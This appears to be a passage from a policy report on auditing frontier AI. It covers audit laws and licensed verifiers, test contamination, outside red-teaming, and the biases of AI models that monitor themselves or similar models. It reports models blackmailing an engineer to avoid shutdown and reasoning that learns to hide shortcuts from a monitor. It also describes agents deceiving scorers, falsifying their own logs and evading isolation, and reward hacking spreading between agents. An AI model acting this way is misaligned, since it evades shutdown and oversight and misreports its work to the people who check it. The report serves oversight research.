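The Illinois law addresses the crudest way of influencing an auditor, which is to pay more for a good result. But an AI company that dislikes this year's report can still hire a different auditor next time, and the law doesn't require it to explain the change. Among Gujarat's pollution auditors, knowing that a plant could replace them in this way caused most of the damage.

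The company also has much control over the scope of the audit, because it writes the rules the auditor applies. The Illinois law requires the framework to define the level of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the company sets that level. A company that set it too high could follow its framework fully and receive a clean report on a dangerous model. The White House accord has the same weakness, since each company writes the standards for its own controls.

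This arrangement still has some value, because auditors could catch a company that promised to test every model before staff used it and then skipped the test to meet a deadline. California, New York and Illinois also require companies to publish their frameworks, so anyone can criticise a weak threshold. But critics outside the company can't see the evidence behind the threshold. The auditor has seen that evidence but has no duty under the Illinois law to say whether the threshold is sensible.

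### Licensed verifiers

Some members of Congress want outside checkers to judge a company's rules as well as its compliance with them. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have required large developers to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which kept the licensing of these organisations. It was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to the bill-tracking service LegiScan.

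Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would decide whether a very large developer's framework would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if the developer followed it properly. King supports this in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* because Congress would not have to write technical standards into a law that would soon be out of date. Fathom, an organisation that also supports the bill, likes the idea of licensed verifiers competing to improve their methods, with the government able to revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proves unreliable.

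The penalties would be far heavier than under state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million per violation per day, so a company that ignored one requirement for a year could owe $365 million. In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could also order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only by its own staff, which would move part of the approver's role outside the company.

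Licensing would keep out incompetent verifiers, and the threat of losing a licence would discourage outright fraud. But if developers can choose their verifier, competition could make verifiers more lenient as well as more skilled. Gujarat's regulator could decertify dishonest auditors, but that didn't stop the false readings. The government would need staff to repeat some of the verifiers' work and find out which ones deserved to lose their licences. The title of a post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, raises a related worry.

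Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, objects that the bill lacks truly independent verification and records made as events happen. Without such records, a verifier who arrives months after a decision has to rely on what people remember or on documents they wrote after they knew the outcome.

Other critics object that the bill would stop states from passing new laws on outside audits, transparency and incident reporting for these developers. The June draft had a three-year limit on state laws, and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A single national audit would be cheaper than several similar ones, but Illinois passed its audit requirement while Congress was still discussing the idea. Virginia has been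 more cautious and asked its officials to study whether IVOs would work.

### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's plan

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

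There is a reasonable case against licensing evaluators. Few organisations can test these models well, and a slow licensing office might shut out a small non-profit that does excellent work. But without licences, somebody else has to set a minimum standard for evaluators, and that would probably be the company hiring them. The court test is harder to defend, because a government that must prove an imminent catastrophe needs strong evidence, and the company would hold most of it.

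In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a tougher plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs and give the government power to block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Of these proposals, his plan would bring in an outside approver earliest, which matters because a company can start using a model as soon as training ends.

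Several AI companies' chief executives had already called in September for evaluators inside labs. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that evaluators with access much like an employee's could examine risks that don't show up in outside tests of a model, such as weak monitoring of the company's own AI agents. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for escalating urgent concerns.

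Embedding evaluators in AI companies resembles the integrated form in IEEE's classification. The evaluators would learn of problems sooner, but after months among the staff they might start to share the staff's assumptions. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, calls for several evaluation organisations in each company and encourages them to publish their disagreements. It also says that the companies should not own or govern these organisations or do other significant business with them, and that evaluators should keep full editorial control. These conditions are stricter than the Illinois law, which does not explicitly ban other business between a developer and its auditor.

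Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for example by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Auditing alone probably wouldn't price out smaller rivals if Congress copied the states' revenue threshold. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit would cost the smallest company above the threshold at most about 0.1 per cent of its revenue. A compulsory wait between models would also fall hardest on the leading labs, including Anthropic.

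The leaked bill supports Sacks's charge better than the plan he was criticising does, because the bill would have protected Anthropic from stricter state laws and made it hard for the government to block the company's models. A company can sincerely worry about AI and still write rules that suit itself. Whichever company's draft Congress started from, it could guard against this by having a public body assign the evaluators and decide what they examine.

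## Why should red teams, tests and graders be kept out of the hands of those who train the model?

Even when a public body chooses and pays the evaluator and gets it full access, the score can be worthless if the developer has trained the model on the evaluator's questions. Schools have the same problem when a teacher gets hold of the exam paper and drills the class on it. The marks go up, but even an honest examiner can no longer tell which pupils understand the subject.

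Developers can easily end up training an AI model to score well without doing what they intended. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model attempts a task many times, a grader (a program or another model) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model gets better at whatever the grader rewards, which is rarely exactly what the developer wanted. A separate test can reveal the difference, but if the developer also trains on that test, the score will rise whether the model has improved or has only learned to pass.

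### How a test leaks into training

Suppose an evaluator writes 100 scenarios to test whether a model deceives its users when deception would be advantageous. An honest model passes the test 95 per cent of the time and a deceitful one 10 per cent. If the evaluator initially thought the two equally likely, a pass raises the probability that the model is honest from 50 per cent to about 90 per cent.

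Now suppose the model fails, and the evaluator shows the builder the scenarios to explain why. The builder's engineers, facing a deadline, get another model to write several thousand similar scenarios with honest answers and add them to the training data. A deceitful model might then pass 90 per cent of the time, because it has learned how to behave in such scenarios. Starting again from even odds, a pass would put the chance that the model is sound at only 51 per cent. The extra training may also have made the model more honest in general, but this test can no longer show whether it did.

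A test can leak without anyone copying it. If the evaluator publishes the scenarios, a later model may be trained on them as part of its web data. A team can also fit a model to a test just by using the test to choose between versions. Suppose the team trains 20 versions, each of which would fail 10 per cent of such scenarios in the long run, tests them all on the same 100 scenarios and keeps the version with the best score. By luck alone, that version will fail about five on average, but it would fail about ten of 100 new scenarios.

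The usual protection is a held-out test, which the evaluator keeps from the people who train the model. Many AI researchers use the term more loosely, for any test whose questions are absent from the training data. The people who train the model can check their scores on such a test as often as they like and choose their methods accordingly, so the scores gradually become less reliable.

### Anthropic's training on look-alike scenarios

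Anthropic has published an unusually clear example. In an earlier study, it put models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Its Claude 4 models sometimes did so. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes attempts to correct this, starting with the obvious remedy, training on similar dilemmas.

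Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted temptation reduced its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the training answers were rewritten so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1 per cent.

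This kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations, so anyone who saw only those three tests would have wrongly thought the fault was almost fixed. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" while leaving most of the misalignment in place.

Anthropic trained two of its released models on such dilemmas. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations very unlike its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

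Another kind of training worked much better. Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked the AI for advice, so the AI itself faced no temptation. This produced the same improvement on the three tests with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and this time the model also did better on the wider audit. Because the training material looked so different from the tests, a good score on them was still evidence of how the model would behave in other situations.

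The tests were held out only in the looser sense, though, because the same company trained the models, ran the tests and used the scores to decide which remedies to keep. Kutasov and colleagues recommend repeating this cycle until a remedy also works on a held-out test. This is good engineering, but after enough rounds the team will have fitted its remedies to that test too. They acknowledge that a score of zero on the current tests doesn't guarantee safe behaviour elsewhere. They also chose models whose initial training had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so those models could not have learned of it, though later models may well have.

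### Penalising what a monitor reads

A monitor can lose its value in the same way. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating, such as writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that mistakenly let a penalty for such shortcuts reach the written reasoning.

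Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words related to cheating became 61 per cent rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

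A manager who tracked only the reasoning would have reported that cheating had fallen by more than half. A perfect reader of that reasoning could have caught at most 89 per cent of the shortcuts at the start and 64 per cent at the end. A second monitor reading the same text would have added little, because the penalty had changed the text.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer shown to the grader. The model in that run kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. The affected run was small and did not produce a model that Google released, so the figures may not carry over to larger models. But the direction of the effect is to be expected, because punishing a model for admitting to a shortcut can teach it either to stop taking shortcuts or to stop admitting to them, and the second is often easier to learn.

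Dragan and Popa give the episode as a reason for Google's policy of not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. The drawback is that engineers who see a model planning to cheat are not allowed to penalise the plan. They can still fix the task that rewarded cheating, or improve how the grader inspects the finished work. A monitor can also block an action or alert a person without feeding its output back into training.

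This separation matters more as developers rely more on AI monitors to watch AI agents. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are already weakening. A developer that trains against its monitor would speed up that decline.

### What an outside red team adds

A red team is a group of people or AI systems that attacks a model or its safeguards to find weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum argues that an internal red team knows the system better than an outside one. But the internal team probably helped decide which weaknesses the company should worry about, so training has already dealt with much of what the team would think of trying. The developer has had no chance to train on an outside team's attacks.

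Results for one model show how much this separation can matter. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a safety overview that described it as better than its predecessor at respecting security boundaries and staying within the scope of its instructions. Later that month, UK AISI's red team published its own evaluation. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other programs depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models.

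Both findings can be true, because a model may stay within its instructions more often across the situations OpenAI simulated and less often in the ones UK AISI invented. The two results don't suggest that OpenAI hid anything. But a customer who had read only OpenAI's overview would have been too confident, and OpenAI would not have found the problem by running its own tests more carefully.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

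A company can also get new attacks from a competitor. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for problems such as flattery, self-preservation, help with misuse and abilities that could undermine safety tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Both companies relaxed some safeguards on their models so that the tests could run.

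Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found none of the models seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including requests about making drugs. In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models were very good at keeping to a developer's rules when a user tried to talk them out of it, but they did less well than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The Claude models also refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in tests of factual accuracy, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more things up.

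OpenAI wrote that most of Anthropic's findings matched problems it was already working on. This overlap is reassuring about OpenAI's priorities, but it also suggests that two leading labs tend to look for the same problems. OpenAI learned something newer from Anthropic's more unusual scenarios, including tests of whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", which its own usual tests did not cover.

Some of the comparisons were biased in favor of the model being tested. OpenAI's red team developed one set of hostile conversations by probing OpenAI's own models until they failed, then replayed the same conversations to Claude. Claude did well, as OpenAI had expected, because nobody had searched for weaknesses specific to Claude. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions and said that each company's familiarity with its own models made a fair comparison difficult.

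Checks between competitors have other limits. This exchange covered only models that were already on sale, so neither company could have delayed a release by finding a fault. Few companies would give an unreleased model to a rival, who might learn from it. A rival has a commercial reason to look hard for faults, but each company also had a reason to soften its criticism, because it knew the other was about to publish results on its models. Access also depends on relations between the two businesses. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access shortly afterwards in a dispute over terms of use. Even if the dispute had nothing to do with the tests, it shows how easily such an arrangement can end.

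### Evaluators make mistakes too

A test can be wrong even when it is kept away from the model's builder. OpenAI used an automated grader in the exchange, and the grader's errors made Claude look weaker than o3 in one jailbreak scenario. Once OpenAI allowed for those errors, the two models were about level.

In December 2026 a government evaluator, the AI Security Institute, reported a different kind of mistake in its own work, a setup error that gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start in a hacking test. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network built with no deliberate way in, to see whether models could find one by themselves. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the model broke in on all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took just over five hours and cost an estimated $50. The institute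 had also switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, and the network had no security staff watching it.

The missing safeguards and staff were deliberate, and sensible for measuring what a model can do at its most dangerous. The head start was a mistake that made the model look somewhat more capable than it might otherwise have, and a mistake in the other direction could have hidden a dangerous ability. Readers can allow for this mistake because the institute disclosed it. Because evaluators can make such mistakes, they should let the developer point out factual errors before publication, but not veto the conclusions, and a second evaluator should repeat the most important tests.

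### The agents that went after the scorer

Tests should be kept away from the models being tested as well as from the people who build them. In July 2026, OpenAI failed to keep its models away from a test. The company was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent has to exploit a known software flaw and an automated scorer decides whether it has succeeded. Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, later investigated what happened and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

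OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Many had received impossible tasks, because the test's designers had not realised that the flaw in question could not be exploited. These agents looked for other ways to get a passing score, and soon dozens or hundreds at a time were working together on ways to deceive the scorer. About 700 went on to attack the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents did this mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

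The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions because they expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers, though OpenAI had not built such a check. About 7 per cent of the records the investigators examined contained falsified entries, all of them small.

An evaluator needs a scorer and a set of records that the system under test can't reach, and here the agents could reach both. This is the same failure of separation of duties as letting a storekeeper edit the stock book. It casts doubt on more than the results where agents cheated. If agents can pool their work, a thousand results are no longer a thousand separate measurements of what one agent can do, and if they can alter the records, the evaluator can't be sure which results to discard.

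A milder case occurred in mid-June. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes how researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were meant to have read-only access to the internet, but they used the wiki to ask one another for answers and share ways round their restrictions. Outside evaluators face the same difficulty. UK AISI has reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent in one of its own cyber tests, and in October it described the security changes it had made and the work still to do.

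### How far the investigators could see

OpenAI invited the investigators in while its own inquiry was still under way and gave them about 1,300 records, including the agents' unedited reasoning. They spent six days at the company over three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first visit and arranged the others after the investigators pointed out gaps in the data. The report would have been much weaker without the later two.

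OpenAI still set the boundaries of the investigation. It chose the dates to cover, and the investigation left out earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans for preventing a repeat. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The wish to keep developers willing to take part influenced some of their drafting, as it had in METR's pilot earlier in the year.

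There was far too much material for three people to read, so AI agents did much of the analysis, though the investigators describe these agents as often unreliable. Using AI agents to help humans check other AI agents is awkward, but it will probably become common.

The report explains the agents' actions much better than it explains why they were disposed to take them. The Decoder, a news site, reports that METR has called for independent investigators to also look into root causes, including whether particular training runs had rewarded similar behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Such an inquiry matters because the obvious remedy, training the next model on records of this incident, could repeat the problem that Kutasov and colleagues found with the blackmail dilemmas. The model would learn to behave well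 in tests that looked like ExploitGym, but not necessarily elsewhere.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely than earlier ones to cheat on complex tasks. That result is less reassuring if the companies had trained the models on anything like the tests used to measure it.

### What the builder needs to know

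The engineers who build a model can fairly object to this secrecy, because a test that finds a fault is of little use if nobody tells them what the fault is. It would be absurd for a lab to leave a known danger in place to keep its test uncontaminated.

Whether to keep a test from the people who train the model depends partly on the kind of fault it reveals. Kutasov and colleagues think it sensible to train directly on a narrow problem, such as a single jailbreak, because fixing that jailbreak is the only aim. They object to doing so when the test represents a much broader problem, as the blackmail dilemmas did. An evaluator can usually describe a broad fault to the trainers in detail without giving them the test that revealed it.

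| What the evaluator has | Share it with the builder? | What it is good for afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the fault and how often it appears | Yes | The test behind it remains usable |
| A sample of the failed cases | Yes | Checking that an old fault has not come back |
| An attack that works and could do serious harm | Yes, in full and at once | The same, once the evaluator has written new attacks |
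| The remaining cases and the details of the scoring | No | Showing whether a repair worked |
| A monitor's verdicts on a model's reasoning | For investigation, but not as a reward in training | The monitor remains usable |

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks by rerunning attacks that had worked on earlier models, to check that they no longer worked, and then having its latest automated attackers look for new ones. Rerunning old attacks can show that a fix has failed, but only the new attacks give much evidence of how the model will hold up against an attacker with new ideas. OpenAI's attackers came from inside the company, however, so testing by an outside team would still be useful.

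Suppose an evaluator randomly splits 200 scenarios into two halves and finds that a model fails 20 in each. The evaluator gives one half to the builder and withholds the other. After the repair, the model fails only two of the scenarios the builder saw. If it still fails 18 of the withheld scenarios, the builder has fixed the model's behavior on the examples but not the underlying fault. If it fails two or three of them, the repair at least also works on similar scenarios.

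That is less reassuring than it looks, because the same people wrote both halves with the same idea of the fault. Anthropic's repaired models had also learned to handle dilemmas they had never seen, but only when those resembled the ones in training. The evaluator therefore needs another test of a different kind, preferably written by someone else, before concluding that the fault is gone. The evaluator should also count how many scores the builder has received from each hidden test, and retire the test after a set number, because a builder can learn from scores alone.

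One drawback of hidden tests is that developers can't challenge what they haven't seen. ExploitGym included impossible tasks, which shows that test designers make mistakes, so a developer that fails a secret test has good reason to ask whether the test was fair. A second evaluator could review the hidden material on the developer's behalf. Evaluators can also publish each test after retiring it so that anyone can judge its quality, though later models may then train on it.

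New tests cost money, and some, such as a simulated company network, take a lot of work to build. Evaluators will be tempted to reuse them, and a developer that wants a quick release will be happy to let them. The arrangements that let evaluators run tests on a developer's computers without the developer reading the questions are useful partly because they help an expensive test stay valid for more than one model.

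## What is lost when an AI model is monitored by itself or by a model of the same family?

Once staff or customers start using a model, a monitor has to catch whatever the tests missed. AI agents produce far more work than people can read, so the monitor is usually an AI model too, often the same one. For example, a developer may ask a coding agent whether the change it just made to a program is safe to accept.

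Researchers have found that a model is lenient when judging actions it has just taken and tends to give higher marks to models that resemble it. Models from rival developers also make many of the same mistakes, so a company can't get a fully independent monitor just by buying one from another developer.

### A model that marks its own work

Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action more favourably when it appears as the model's own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models by having them rate the same action in different contexts. In the baseline, the action appeared in a fresh conversation, as if a user had pasted it in. In the other versions, it appeared as the model's own work, either in its previous reply or in the same reply as the rating.

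In one experiment, models were asked to fix bugs in real software. The researchers had planted comments in the code, made to look as if the software's maintainers had written them, that told the model to do something unsafe. They kept only the patches (code changes) that followed these instructions and asked the model whether to approve them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it was presented as the model's own work.

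Another experiment tested whether the models could tell working patches from broken ones. Each model rated its own patches for correctness, and the software's official tests determined which ones worked. Khullar and colleagues summarised the ratings using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. A perfect monitor scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in the previous reply and 0.89 when they wrote and rated it in the same reply. This means they ranked about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in a fresh conversation and about 11 in 100 in the same reply.

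Ratings of broken patches rose more than ratings of working ones, so a developer can't fully restore the lost accuracy by changing the pass mark. Raising it would have been enough if all the ratings had risen by the same amount.

A few of the errors were extreme. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes leaked confidential documents by email. It sometimes rated the risk of a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 when shown it in a fresh conversation, but rated the same leak at 0 when it appeared as its own action. Shifts in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Letting a model reason longer before it answered made no consistent difference.

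When a patch appeared in a fresh conversation, naming the monitor or anyone else as its author typically moved the average rating by less than half a point out of 10. The bias was strongest when the monitor really had written the patch, and was often much smaller or absent when the researchers put another model's patch in place of the monitor's own earlier reply.

A developer can easily miss this problem if it tests a monitor on a stock set of patches that other models wrote. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor, such a test gave an AUROC of 0.99, even in the formats that produced 0.89 and 0.92 on the model's own patches. The developer would then set its pass mark based on much better performance than the monitor would have when checking its own patches.

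The remedy is to copy the action into a new conversation before asking the model to judge it. This takes more computation than a follow-up question, which can reuse computation from the original conversation. Khullar and colleagues studied simple tasks rather than long sessions with many steps, so the size of the bias in everyday agent work is uncertain. Some researchers worry that advanced models might deliberately cover for one another, and these results show that a monitor can fail in a similar way without any such intention.

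### Why judges give similar models higher marks

A model has the same knowledge in a new conversation. If it misreads a problem, it will write code that fits the misreading, and it may well misread the problem again when it checks the code.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that models can favour their own output even when the right answer is a matter of fact. They asked twelve models to judge whether code would pass certain tests, then compared the verdicts with the real results. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to approve its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the ratio was about 1.8, and a few models showed no bias towards their own code.

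GPT-5 was also the most accurate of the twelve judges, with 97 per cent of its verdicts correct. It passed other models' failing code so rarely that even a modest error rate on its own failing code could make the ratio between the two rates very large. A manager choosing a judge by overall accuracy would have picked GPT-5, which is a good choice for checking almost any other model's code but not its own.

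Hiding the author's name from a model that judges its own work does little to reduce its bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models judged answers to medical questions, including their own. Every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8 per cent of the bias. This fits the finding of Khullar and colleagues that stating the author makes little difference.

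The preference extends to other models in the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four families of open-weight models and never let a judge see its own answers. Some families write better answers, which can make a judge look biased when it supports its own family more than the others. This explained most of the Qwen judge's strong apparent bias. The study therefore compared how much support different judges gave the same answers. Each family's answers got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the other three judges.

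Familiarity seems to explain part of the family effect. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge per token (a word or part of a word), and allowing for this cut the estimated effect by 61 per cent. Awuni and colleagues avoid calling familiarity the cause.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked a broader question, whether judges favour any model that resembles them, whoever made it. To answer it they needed a measure of resemblance. Counting how often two models agree is not enough, because good models agree most of the time just by being right. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), corrects for this:

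CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that two models pick the same option on a multiple-choice question, calculated from the probabilities each model gives to the options. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their wrong answers evenly. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If they were unrelated, both would be right on 64 per cent of the questions and both would pick the same wrong option on about 1.3 per cent, so their expected agreement is about 65.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more often than unrelated models of the same accuracy would.

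Nine judges then marked free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the link remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for each model's accuracy. One judge, the largest Qwen model, marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's. But on the multiple-choice version, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

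Much of this apparent favouritism could come from errors the judge shares with the model it is judging. Without an answer key, a judge has to rely on its own knowledge, so it will accept a wrong answer whenever it would have given that answer itself.

Models do not always judge their own family more leniently. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, used three leading models as judges and found no strong sign of this bias. Published estimates range from no effect to a factor of 20, so a company should measure the bias of its own judge on its own task.

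### Different developers, many of the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors, covering more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. In another dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random guessing.

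Models can be expected to agree on wrong answers more often than they would by guessing at random, because people who write exam questions try to make some of the wrong options tempting. The differences between pairs of models are more informative, and they suggest that a vendor's name is a poor guide to what a model has in common with others. In the first dataset, coming from the same company raised a pair's rate of matching errors by only about 2 percentage points, while the rate rose by about 13 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8 per cent of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

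Both 2025 papers used models that are now old, but newer results are similar. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which answer was better in each of 400 pairs. Each was right on 91 to 93 per cent of pairs. But the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), and two judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Across a wider group of leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different developers, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models.

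These figures are imprecise because there were so few errors to count. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.56 figure runs from 0.42 to 0.68. Hossain and colleagues also used smaller models to measure difficulty and check whether the judges were just failing on the hardest pairs. The correlation among leading models hardly changed in this check.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that models' errors were only slightly more correlated within a family than across families. Among 15 models, the correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families on a mixed set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. Chen then gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent, although the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2.3 per cent. No monitor from that pool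 would have answered those 17 correctly. Some of these shared failures may be due to errors in the answer key, but a company that measures its monitors only in pairs could underestimate how often they all fail together.

By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r carry about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine judges from seven model families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and by the formula even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would almost never have been wrong. The best single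 judge did about as well as the panel, or better.

Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included sentences on which those people disagreed. So some of the judges' shared "errors" were probably reasonable readings that most of the 100 people didn't choose.

The highest correlation comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Errors can correlate even between sensible forecasters, because two who both give an event a 30 per cent chance will both look badly wrong if it happens. This affects the human figure too, but that figure comes from other research with different questions, so the gap between people and models may be smaller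 than it looks.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The models in all these studies worked separately. When agents work together and read one another's output, a fault in one can spread to the rest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of them copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to write code to suit a particular test and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to make the faulty test pass.

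Seven per cent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams that shared a record of their members' code, in which an automatic check had labelled each piece "accepted" or "rejected". Ninety-four per cent of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The label itself had a large effect, as adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96 to 68 per cent.

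In another experiment, a copy of the model being reviewed replaced the automatic check, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. So a monitor from the same family can do well when the rule is explicit and the violation is visible in the code. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat.

Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. This is a bit strong, because 34 per cent is far below 94 per cent, though the two figures come from different experiments. Still, a monitor that rejects bad work but leaves it where other agents can read it solves only part of the problem. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected work would stop the spread.

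The timing of a warning also matters. After an honest agent posted a warning about a cheat in the team's chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat carried no label, compared with 82 per cent if the record had already marked it as accepted. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it has passed hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted.

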